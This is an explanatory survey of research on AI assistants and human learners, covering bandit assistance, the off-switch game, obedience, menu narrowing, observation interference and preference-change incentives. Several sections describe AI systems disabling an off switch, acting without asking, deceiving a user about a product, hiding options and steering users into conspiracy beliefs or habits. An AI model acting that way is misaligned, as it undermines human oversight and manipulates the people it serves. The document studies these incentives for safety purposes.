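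### Why her requests have to be informative

A person who learns badly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose she follows a rule known as win-stay-lose-shift, staying with an arm after a reward of 1 and switching to a random other arm after a reward of 0. Alone, she leaves even the best arm whenever it gives 0, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But an assistant that knows her rule can infer the last reward from her next request, and so can play as if it had seen every reward itself. Chan and colleagues prove (Proposition 5) that the pair can match the best possible player of an ordinary bandit.

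Proposition 6 generalises this with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose there are N arms, and the probability that the assistant pulls a wrong arm in round t is at most f(t). Then the requests up to that round must carry at least this many bits of information about which arm is best:

(1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1

To identify a person's favorite among 1,000 restaurants with an error rate of 10%, an assistant needs about 8 bits of information from her requests, as much as eight yes-or-no answers can carry. Her requests cannot carry more information than her own experience does, and the assistant controls that experience. Chan and colleagues conclude that an assistant which always picks the option it currently thinks is best cannot reach the logarithmic regret of good bandit players, because she doesn't experience enough for the assistant to learn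 what it needs from her requests.

A person's requests can be predictable without being informative. An assistant can predict every request of a woman stuck on ramen, but it learns nothing from them about the Ethiopian restaurant. It cannot fully predict the requests of the win-stay-lose-shift player because they depend on payouts it hasn't seen, so it can learn about those payouts from them. An assistant scored on how well it predicts requests would do better with the woman, while one scored on the person's enjoyment would do better with the player, provided its horizon is long enough to use what it learns.

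Learning from requests alone is also slow. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), a system observes only whether a user accepts each recommendation, and she rejects an item only when another is clearly better. Identifying the best item with an error probability of at most δ then takes on the order of 1/δ recommendations, compared with log(1/δ) if the system could observe her enjoyment directly. Cutting the error probability from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations, rather than about 1.5 times as many. The paper's method first builds up the user's experience across all the items and only then starts dropping the ones she rejects.

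### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues also used PPO to train assistants, which were neural networks with memory, for games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave 1 point with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and each arm's probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A player who knew the best arm would earn 40 points on average. The results are averages over 100,000 simulated games.

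The simulations included five learners. One was the win-stay-lose-shift player, and another was a nearly greedy learner that picks at random one time in ten. The Thompson sampler asks for each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The upper-credible-limit learner, developed as a model of how people play bandits, favours arms it is unsure about and adds some noise. The last learner follows the Gittins index, the optimal strategy for a bandit with discounted rewards and no final round. The simulations also included, for comparison, a person who knows her tastes and makes occasional random mistakes.

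The researchers then paired every simulated person with every assistant, including assistants trained for a different kind of person. The table shows how many points the assistant added or subtracted over the 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone.

| How the person chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she knows her tastes | Assistant assumes another way of learning |
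|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 to −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 to +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 to +0.66 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 to +2.51 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 to −0.28 |
| Knows her tastes | +1.46 | (the right model) | −3.09 to +1.28 |

An assistant that assumed the learner already knew her tastes did worse than no assistance for four of the five learners. The nearly greedy learner's score fell the most, as one would expect if the assistant was overriding her accidental exploration. In 16 of the 20 pairings, an assistant with a wrong model of how she learns did better than one that assumed she had nothing to learn. The assistant trained for the nearly greedy learner helped all four of the learners who left room for improvement. The Gittins learner scored lower than she did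 alone, even with an assistant trained for her. Chan and colleagues attribute this to their approximate training method, since an assistant that simply obeyed her would not have lowered her score.

An assistant that only watches can make the same error. The researchers compared how much probability observers placed on the true payouts after five requests, with and without a model of learning. For three of the five learners, an observer that assumed the person knew her tastes had a worse estimate than before it saw any requests.

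They also tested Proposition 6 by measuring how much a learner's first five requests revealed about the best arm, using more and less random versions of the nearly greedy player and the Thompson sampler. The more the requests revealed, the lower the regret with an assistant (correlation −0.82). Simulated people who responded more deterministically to their experience were easier to help. They follow fixed rules, so no assistant could make them more consistent. An assistant that could make a person more consistent might raise its score by doing so, and the person would share the gain as long as she still learned from every payout.

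In one variant of the game, the assistant moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. It sees her choices only if it lets her make them. The trained assistants settled into three phases. They first pulled the arms about equally often, so that she could form a good estimate of each. Then they let her choose and watched. Finally, they stopped letting her choose and pulled the arm they had identified as the best for her. Assistants trained for a person who knows her tastes skipped the first phase.

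So an assistant with the right model lengthens exploration early in the game and ends it later. Ending it is right in this game because the payouts never change and the game stops after 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple bandit strategies in place of real human behaviour, and that nothing else in the game changes as the person acts.

### What suggestions did to real players

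Most assistants in use advise people without overriding them. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested that arrangement with 52 people, who played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. For each pull, players named the machine they would pick, saw an algorithm's suggestion, and then made their final choice. The algorithms ranged from one that picked at random 90% of the time to one that nearly always chose the machine with the best record.

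Players switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, roughly once per game, but the suggestions changed what they chose later. The most useful algorithm steadily reduced its own exploration to zero by the last pull. People playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine it would have suggested, but fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. Players with this algorithm did better than either people or the algorithm alone.

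A second algorithm, which kept exploring throughout, did almost as well on its own, with a regret of 23 against the first algorithm's 22. But people paired with it did 6 points worse. An assistant's effect on a person's exploration can therefore matter more than how well the assistant would play in their place.

The experiment gives less support to the worry that a greedy adviser makes people greedy. Players took about 2.5 pulls to reach the machines that the nearly greedy algorithm favoured, whether or not they saw its suggestions. The algorithm's effect on scores seemed to depend on the player. Among the 31 people who kept exploring throughout the game, 39% got their best score with it, compared with 7% of the 21 who explored early and then settled. The researchers sorted people into these groups by hand after seeing how they played, so this difference still needs to be confirmed.

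*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) models a possible longer-term effect of such help. Two people get the same amount of assistance with a problem, one before and one after searching for solutions on her own. If independent search broadens a person's range faster than the narrowing effect of assistance wears off, the person who got help first explores less, even after the help has stopped. If the narrowing wears off faster, the person who got help later explores less. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but contains no data.

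### Patience when the assistant chooses what she sees

An assistant with a short planning horizon can cut a person's learning short even when it has a perfect model of the person and the same goal. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study an algorithm that decides which test results a doctor sees. The doctor makes the diagnosis, and the algorithm is designed to make it accurate. In their example, the correct weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but she gives it far too much weight.

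If the algorithm shows the doctor all three test results, her squared error on the first patient is 0.2525. If it hides the first test, her error is 0.0925. Suppose she learns a test's correct weight after using it once. If she has seen all three, she makes no error on later patients, but if the first test stays hidden, her error is 0.09 on each later patient. Over two patients, hiding the test is better, with a total error of 0.1825 against 0.2525. Over three, showing it is better, with 0.2525 against 0.2725. An algorithm that minimizes her total error over only one or two patients would therefore keep her from learning to use the best test.

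Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm chooses more informative tests as it gives more weight to the future, and that if it is patient enough, it always chooses the most informative set. Faster learning by the doctor has a similar effect. They also prove that if the test results are independent, the algorithm has an optimal strategy that chooses the same tests for every patient.

Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, show that this last result does not hold when test results are correlated. A doctor who always sees chest X-rays and blood cultures but never oxygen levels can still guess the oxygen level from the other results. She then weighs her guess by how much she believes oxygen matters, so if that belief is wrong, her diagnoses suffer even though she never sees the test. Seeing it a few times early on would correct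 the belief. They also prove that the best fixed set of tests can be worse than the best strategy by a factor that grows without limit as the algorithm puts more weight on the future.

The best strategy is to explore and then commit. For a limited time the algorithm varies the tests so that the doctor learns how to weigh them, and after that it keeps to a single set, apart from ties. The researchers work out the simplest case exactly, with two equally important tests of which the doctor sees one at a time. The algorithm should alternate between them if their correlation ρ exceeds a threshold:

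ρ* = √[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²)]

The algorithm's discount factor is δ, and the doctor's error in weighing a test shrinks by a factor of α each time she sees it. With α = 1.1 and δ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.23. With δ = 0.85, it rises to about 0.71, so an algorithm that gives less weight to future outcomes keeps showing her the same test in many cases where one that gives them more weight would vary the tests.

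In simulations, exploration lasted longer when the tests were more strongly correlated. In one example with two tests, it lasted 49 rounds at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. The best fixed choice achieved 93% of the optimal performance at a correlation of 0.5 and 53% at 0.99, based on a comparison of the two strategies' errors. Errors of 50% in the algorithm's assumptions about the doctor reduced performance by at most 19%. All the doctors were simulated, and they learned about a test only by seeing it.

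The commitment phase also cuts exploration short, and in this model doing so is optimal. Once the algorithm commits, the doctor's beliefs about the tests she no longer sees stop changing, even if they are wrong. The algorithm leaves those errors in place because correcting them would lose more accuracy than it would gain. This is easier to accept for medical tests than for tastes. The correct weight of a blood test is fixed in this model, but an assistant that stopped offering someone new things once it had learned enough could hold her to the tastes she had while she was still finding out what she liked.

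## When does an assistant gain by removing options or hiding information?

An assistant can gain by removing someone's options or hiding information from her, even if she has finished exploring and knows exactly what she likes. Removing options helps when the assistant's guess about what she wants is more reliable than her own choice. Hiding information helps when it leads her to choose better. Neither ever helps if she always chooses well and knows everything the assistant knows, and the simplest proof involves a robot with an off switch.

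### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that has a plan and a person who can switch the robot off. The plan is worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, for instance by disabling the switch, which yields U;
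- propose the plan and wait, so that she either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the robot off (0);
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational person lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is positive, so a robot that waits carries out the good plans and none of the bad ones. Compared with the better of the other two actions, waiting gains

min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

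The first term is the value the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting immediately. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose an assistant wants to book a table for the woman from the earlier examples. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the booking is worth 4 to her and a 30% chance that it spoils her evening, which is worth −6. Booking without asking has an expected value of 1, and asking first has an expected value of 0.7 · 4 = 2.8. Even if the assistant is 95% sure she would like the table, asking is better, with an expected value of 3.8 compared with 3.5 for booking. Her answer is free information about U, so Good's theorem applies here too.

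Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results fail if getting the person's answer has a downside. In the booking example, the assistant that is 70% sure would book without asking if the interruption lowered her payoff by more than 1.8, and the one that is 95% sure would do so if the reduction were more than 0.3.

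### A person who sometimes chooses badly

Now suppose she is noisily rational and lets the plan go ahead with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λU)). With λ = 0.25, she accepts the good booking 73% of the time and the bad one 18% of the time. Asking her still gives a higher expected utility when the assistant is 70% confident that the booking is good (1.72 against 1), but booking without her is better at 95% confidence (3.5 against 2.72). The two options are equally good at about 82%.

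Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope π′ measures how much more likely she is to accept a plan as it gets better. The first term is therefore the value of her judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of U defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. The researchers' example is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

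Making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants would make it defer more but also make it less useful, and in their calculations this loss grew with the number of options the robot had. They also warn that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a person who gives a robot a series of orders. They proved that the best robot always obeys if and only if she is rational. If she is noisily rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on its estimate does better than one that obeys every order. The more erratic she is, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the robot also learns more slowly. These results assume that the robot's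 model of her is right. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should and may do worse than a fully obedient one. If the model includes irrelevant extra features, the robot obeys more often.

### Narrowing a menu

An assistant can also override someone by arranging what she gets to choose from. As an illustration, suppose the woman picks dinner from three dishes, one worth 2 to her and the others worth 1 each, and the assistant is unsure which one is her favourite. With λ = 1, she picks the best dish with probability

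e² / (e² + e + e) = 57.6%

and gets 1.576 on average. If the assistant leaves only the dish it thinks is best, and is right with probability q, she gets 1 + q on average. It therefore gains by removing the other two dishes exactly when q is above 57.6%.

If the assistant considers the other two dishes equally likely to be her favourite, removing just one of them is never the best choice. The full menu is better when the probability that the assistant's top guess is her favourite is below 57.6%, and offering only that dish is better when it is above. But if the assistant is certain that one dish is not her favourite and considers the other two equally likely, removing that dish raises her average to 1.731, because she picks the better of two dishes 73.1% of the time.

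The threshold depends on how well she chooses. With λ = 3 she picks the best dish 91% of the time, so the assistant should leave the menu alone unless it is more than 91% sure of her favourite. If it is 70% sure and wrongly assumes that λ is 1, it narrows the menu and cuts her average from 1.91 to 1.70.

### What a removed option would have revealed

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of her favourite and considers the other two dishes equally likely. If it plans for one evening at a time, it offers only its guess and expects a payoff of 1.6. It learns nothing from her order, because she would choose the only dish on the menu whatever her favourite was. Its confidence therefore stays at 60%, and it offers the same dish every evening, even if its guess is wrong.

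The assistant loses 0.024 on average by leaving the full menu open for one evening. There is a 43% chance that she orders the dish it had guessed. Its confidence in that guess then rises to 80%, and serving only that dish the next evening is worth 1.80. If she orders one of the others, its confidence in its first guess falls to 45%. Its best option is then to remove the dish that it did not guess and she did not order, which is worth 1.62. The second evening is therefore worth 1.70 on average, compared with 1.6 if the assistant had narrowed the menu at once.

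An assistant that takes even two evenings into account therefore leaves the full menu available on the first. In this example the person already knows her tastes, so only the assistant learns from her choice. If she were still discovering them, a narrowed menu would deprive her of evidence too.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the robot knows nothing that the person doesn't. Garber and colleagues drop this condition but keep the person rational. In their main example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

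| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks about code for 2.0. This is the only optimal strategy, so the assistant bypasses her half the time even though it shares her goals entirely and she makes no mistakes.

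This happens because she cannot see which code the assistant has. If the assistant could tell her the code, it could ask her every time. She would refuse whenever the code did not match, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal strategy in which it always defers.

But partial remedies can backfire. In a variant with three system versions, when the woman can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks. When she can see the whole number, the average rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code. Better information lets the pair run the code in a better set of cases, which may take less asking. A limited channel for messages can also reduce asking. These are constructed examples with a single decision, and the researchers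 leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what the assistant's question reveals. In the file example, a woman who knows the assistant's strategy can infer from being asked at all that the code is for 2.0. They prove that when the person does not make such inferences, better information can lower the pair's reward, so the assistant may gain by keeping her less informed.

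### Three reasons to hide information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study that possibility in an assistance game where the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world. An action by the assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her strictly more information. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's strategy still has accurate beliefs, though less certain ones.

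One reason for an assistant to interfere is that it knows something it can't convey any other way. A programmer has a list of ten versions of CUDA, a software package, and needs one that is available and works with the rest of her software. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible, and all it can do is hide entries. In every optimal pair of strategies it hides some, and the simplest approach is to hide exactly the incompatible ones. Each hidden entry, taken alone, gives her less information, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, judged by whole strategies, an optimal pair never needs interference. Judged action by action, it needs none if the assistant has no private information or can send the person unlimited messages.

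An assistant can also gain by hiding information when this helps it learn what a person wants. For example, a woman has to choose between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine has a fast graphics chip and a little about who made its main processor. If neither machine has a fast graphics chip, her choice reveals only the minor preference, so the assistant makes one of them look as if it has the chip. If her possible preferences are equally likely, this lowers her payoff from the first choice by 0.5 on average, because half the time she gets the processor she likes less. But the assistant then always makes the later choice correctly, which raises her payoff by 5 on average compared with guessing. This is deception in the ordinary sense, since she believes the false description. The incentive disappears if the two can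 communicate freely, but Emmons and colleagues point out that constant questions would be a nuisance when there are many decisions.

The remaining reason is noisy choice, and it applies even if neither side has private information. A woman is choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. From the full manual, she learns which is better and by how much. From a short summary, she learns only which is better, so she values it at 4, the average. With λ = 1, these are the probabilities that she picks the better setting:

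| | Better setting worth 1 | Better setting worth 7 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73.1% | 99.9% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 98.2% | 98.2% | 3.928 |

With the manual, she knows how little depends on the low-stakes choice, so she is careless about it. With the summary, she loses slightly on the high-stakes choice and gains more on the low-stakes one. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but the calculation leaves out the effort of reading. The whole gain comes from her not knowing the stakes, so someone whose mistakes did not depend on the stakes would not benefit.

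They prove that such a game exists for every λ above zero. But more noise does not always strengthen the incentive. In any single decision, a person whose choices are close enough to random does at least as well with more information. With λ = 0.5 in this example, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52.

### How much should an assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game with five products, each worth the sum of two ratings between 0 and 1. The shopper sees only the first rating. The assistant knows the second rating of some products and can hide any product from her. She then makes a noisily rational choice based on the ratings she can see. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second ratings, counting an unknown rating as 0.5.

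The researchers ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting and varied λ from 0.01 to 100. At λ = 0.01, an assistant that knew two of the second ratings did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As λ rose, hiding too much became costly. The game is simple enough to calculate the averages exactly for a shopper who picks at random and for one who always picks the highest rating she can see:

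| Products hidden | Random shopper, assistant knows 2 ratings | Careful shopper, assistant knows none | Careful shopper, assistant knows 2 | Careful shopper, assistant knows all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For a careful shopper, an assistant that knows nothing extra should hide nothing, and one that knows two ratings gains only 0.02 by hiding a product. In the simulations too, more private information favoured more hiding, up to a point. The shopper is simulated and takes what she sees at face value, so the game shows how the incentive varies but is not evidence of what real shopping assistants do.

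### Which of these gains serve the person?

In these games, the person and the assistant share one reward, so if the assistant's model is right, whatever it gains by restricting the person is also a gain for the person on average. For example, an assistant might hide the games and the news on a woman's phone while she finishes a report. If the report is worth 2 to her and each distraction is worth 1, she gets 2 instead of an average of 1.576. Hiding two dishes because the assistant is 60% sure she prefers the third is harder to justify, although the arithmetic is the same.

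Whether the assistant gains by narrowing the menu depends largely on what its score measures. Suppose it scores a point whenever it correctly predicts what she orders. With the full menu, it is right at most 57.6% of the time. If it leaves any one dish, it is right every time, so it gains by removing the others even if it doesn't know what she likes.

An assistant could tell a programmer that a version is incompatible instead of removing it from her list, and she could still install it for a reason the assistant doesn't know about. If telling her would have been easy, the assistant's private information doesn't explain why it hid the version. Either it expects her to choose badly even when she is well informed, or its objective is not her reward.

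Garber and colleagues point out that even a shared reward may leave out part of what she cares about. In the menu example, her favourite dish is worth 2 whether she picks it herself or finds that nothing else is left, so the model gives no weight to a wish to decide for herself. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. An override would also restore some of the evidence lost by narrowing the menu, since her asking for a hidden dish shows the assistant that its guess may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, would instead build protection for people's choices into the objective by rewarding an assistant for the range of goals people can attain.

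## When does an assistant gain by changing what a person wants?

An assistant raises its score by changing what a person wants if two conditions hold. Each moment must be scored by what she wants at that moment, and her new wants must bring in enough extra reward within the assistant's horizon (the number of future steps it counts) to make up for the reward lost in changing them. This is impossible when the assistant cannot change her preferences θ, as in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

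### Letting θ move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that restriction. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision-maker acting step by step, which has states, actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here S is the set of states, A the AI's actions, Θ the possible values of θ, and R_θ the reward function that goes with each value. The rule T gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together:

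T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

An assistant's actions can change what a person wants later. In this model, θ includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their tastes, because all of these affect how they would rate an action. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every reward function and how its actions change θ, so any gain from steering in their examples doesn't come from a mistake about the person.

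In an ordinary decision process, the score is the sum of the rewards. Here the same meal might be worth 10 under Monday's θ and 2 under Friday's, and someone has to decide which θ should judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. One of them judges each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

H is the horizon, and RT stands for "real-time reward". This objective seems sensible because the person living through each moment judges it. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximises something similar, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

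Treating her tastes as part of the state of the world, and writing one reward function that depends on them, does not necessarily avoid the decision. Carroll and colleagues point out that the most straightforward reading of such a function is the present-preferences objective. Armstrong's reward function for the heroin case had this form, and an assistant that maximises it gains by steering the woman even if it never rigs what it learns about her.

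### What counts as an influence incentive

To say that an assistant influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues compare it with an AI that always does nothing, whose policy they write as π_noop. If ξ^θ is the sequence of values that θ goes through, a policy π influences the person when

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best under it makes a person's wants develop differently than they would have without the AI. If even one of the best policies leaves that development unchanged, there is no incentive by this definition.

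Under this definition, an assistant can have an influence incentive even if the influence does nothing for its score. Suppose an assistant's only goal is to spend as little as possible on dinner, and ramen is the cheapest dish. It orders ramen every night, and the woman grows fond of ramen. Her new taste doesn't improve the score, but every best policy causes it, so the assistant has an influence incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over her tastes only if its action affects its score through her tastes, so the assistant ordering ramen has none.

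The broader definition includes harmful side effects, while the narrower one covers only cases in which the assistant gains from the change itself. Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the narrower kind of incentive makes a system safe only if side effects are unlikely to do damage, and they call proving this an open challenge.

Neither concept implies that the influence is bad. The 2026 paper *Constructive Alignment* goes further and takes from the model the insight that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". In the model, however, influence is always avoidable, because doing nothing is always an option and by definition influences nobody. It is plausible that a useful product can't avoid influencing preferences, but that is a separate claim about the world. Outside a model, it is also hard to say what counts as doing nothing. In an example about clickbait, Carroll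 and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks items by upvotes might show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues has an AI that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step, whatever he was before. The rewards depend on which Bob is judging:

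| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over H steps, an AI that does nothing gets 10H. One that shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 to 0), but showing the theories is better over three steps (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). So for any horizon above two, the best policy under the present-preferences objective is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Ordinary Bob would value ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

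The AI gains by converting Bob because satisfying him is worth 100 a step once he is a conspiracy theorist, compared with 10 before. The gain doesn't come from making him more predictable. The AI knows what he wants at every step, so the loss from uncertainty is always zero.

A defender of the objective could reply that if Bob really hated the idea, he would have valued the conversion far below −100, and lower still if he expected to live with it for longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets ordinary Bob set his numbers strategically in response to the conspiracy theorist's. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own, and the two would never settle. The sum also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

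Carroll and colleagues use the same reward values in another example, where Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired but wants it once she is energised. The trainer has the same incentive to influence her as Bob's AI has to influence him, although many people would welcome the trainer's influence.

In another of their examples, the objective favors changing a person against her wishes. In her ordinary state, she gets 5 if the AI does nothing and 0 if it acts. Acting puts her in a state where she gets 25 if the AI does nothing and 20 if it acts. Doing nothing returns her to the ordinary state. In both states she would rather the AI did nothing, by a margin of 5. But over ten steps, an AI that never acts gets 50, and one that acts on every step except the last gets 0 + 8·20 + 25 = 185.

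### When the gain outlasts the cost

Converting Bob becomes worthwhile by the third step because of the particular numbers in that example. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result (Theorem 1) for a person with two possible reward functions. She starts with θ_0, can switch to θ_1 only if the AI takes a certain action in a state it can reach, and can never switch back. The environment is deterministic and has finitely many states and actions.

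The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step when the AI follows policy π for ever from state s and reward function θ, with each step judged by the preferences of that step:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_RT(first h steps)

Let s_0 be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. Suppose there is a policy π and a positive number ε such that

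r̄(π, s′, θ_1) − max r̄(π_0, s_0, θ_0) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π_0 that never influence her. Then the present-preferences objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that reaches the influencing action as quickly as possible, takes it, and then follows π or a version of π at least as good. Getting there may lose the AI a lot of reward, but that loss doesn't depend on how long the AI runs afterwards, while the total gain from having changed her grows with every step. If the loss is C and the gain is ε per step, the gain outweighs the loss after about C/ε steps.

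The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts as soon as the AI leaves him alone. The AI can keep him converted without losing any reward, since the converted Bob likes what keeps him that way. If a new taste faded and renewing it meant giving up a lot of reward, no horizon might be long enough to make the change worthwhile. The objective also has no discounting, and an assistant that gives less weight to later rewards might never make up for the reward it lost by changing the person's preferences.

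### Easier to predict or easier to satisfy

Most assistants do not know what a person wants from one day to the next, so they can also gain by making her wants easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a recommender system scored on predicting clicks can do better by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict, and how a system trained on human feedback can do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Other accounts mention only one of these gains. Farquhar and colleagues write of recommender systems that manipulate users into "more predictable preferences", and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes shifting users towards states that are easier to satisfy.

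Suppose the woman from the earlier examples now wants ramen on half of all days and salad on the other half, with no pattern. The dish she wants is worth 10 after costs, and the other is worth nothing. The assistant averages 5 if it guesses and gets 9 if it asks her, because the interruption subtracts 1.

The assistant can cultivate a habit, after which she wants ramen on 95% of days. This takes a one-off effort that lowers the assistant's total by 5. It then orders ramen without asking and averages 9.5 a day, which is 0.5 more than it would without the habit. The two plans tie at 10 days, so the assistant has an influence incentive only if its horizon is at least 11 days. If it discounts later days and has no final day, it has the incentive when the discount factor is above 0.9.

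All of this gain comes from predictability, since ramen is worth 10 to her on the days she wants it, both before and after the change. The gain cannot exceed the 1 a day lost by asking, and a weak habit produces no gain. If she wanted ramen on only 85% of days, ordering it without asking would average 8.5, less than the 9 from asking, so the assistant would keep asking.

Suppose the same effort could make her want lentil soup every day, which is worth only 9.6 to her. Her wants are then harder to satisfy than before, but the assistant never has to ask and never gets it wrong. It gains 0.6 a day, more than it gains from the ramen habit.

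Finally, suppose the effort could give her a taste for four dishes that are already in the cupboard. She wants each of them equally often, and the right one is worth 12 after costs because they cost almost nothing to supply. A guess is now right one time in four instead of one in two, so she is harder to predict. The assistant still has to ask every day, but it gets 11.

| What she wants | Right dish, after costs | Lost to questions or wrong guesses | Score per day | Effort has paid off by |
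|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramen or salad, equally often | 10 | 1 | 9 | (no effort) |
| Ramen on 95% of days | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | day 11 |
| Lentil soup every day | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 | day 9 |
| Any of four cupboard dishes | 12 | 1 | 11 | day 3 |

An assistant that got better at asking questions, or at predicting without them, would gain less from making someone predictable but no less from making her easy to please. If each question subtracted only 0.4, asking about ramen and salad would yield 9.6. The ramen habit would then be worse than asking, and the lentil soup would be no better, so neither change would be worth the effort. The cupboard dishes would yield 11.6, still 2 a day more than asking about ramen and salad.

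An assistant scored only on whether it guesses her order correctly would never cultivate a taste for the cupboard dishes, because it would be right 25% of the time with them and 100% of the time with the lentil soup.

### The cook who comes to prefer onions

Carroll and colleagues give a less artificial example based on Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. A person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions in the pot and one plate to serve it on, and scores 25 points. The person also has a preference about her job. She gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, on top of the score:

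R_θ = (change in score) + θ·[onion delivered] + (1 − θ)·[plate delivered]

Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

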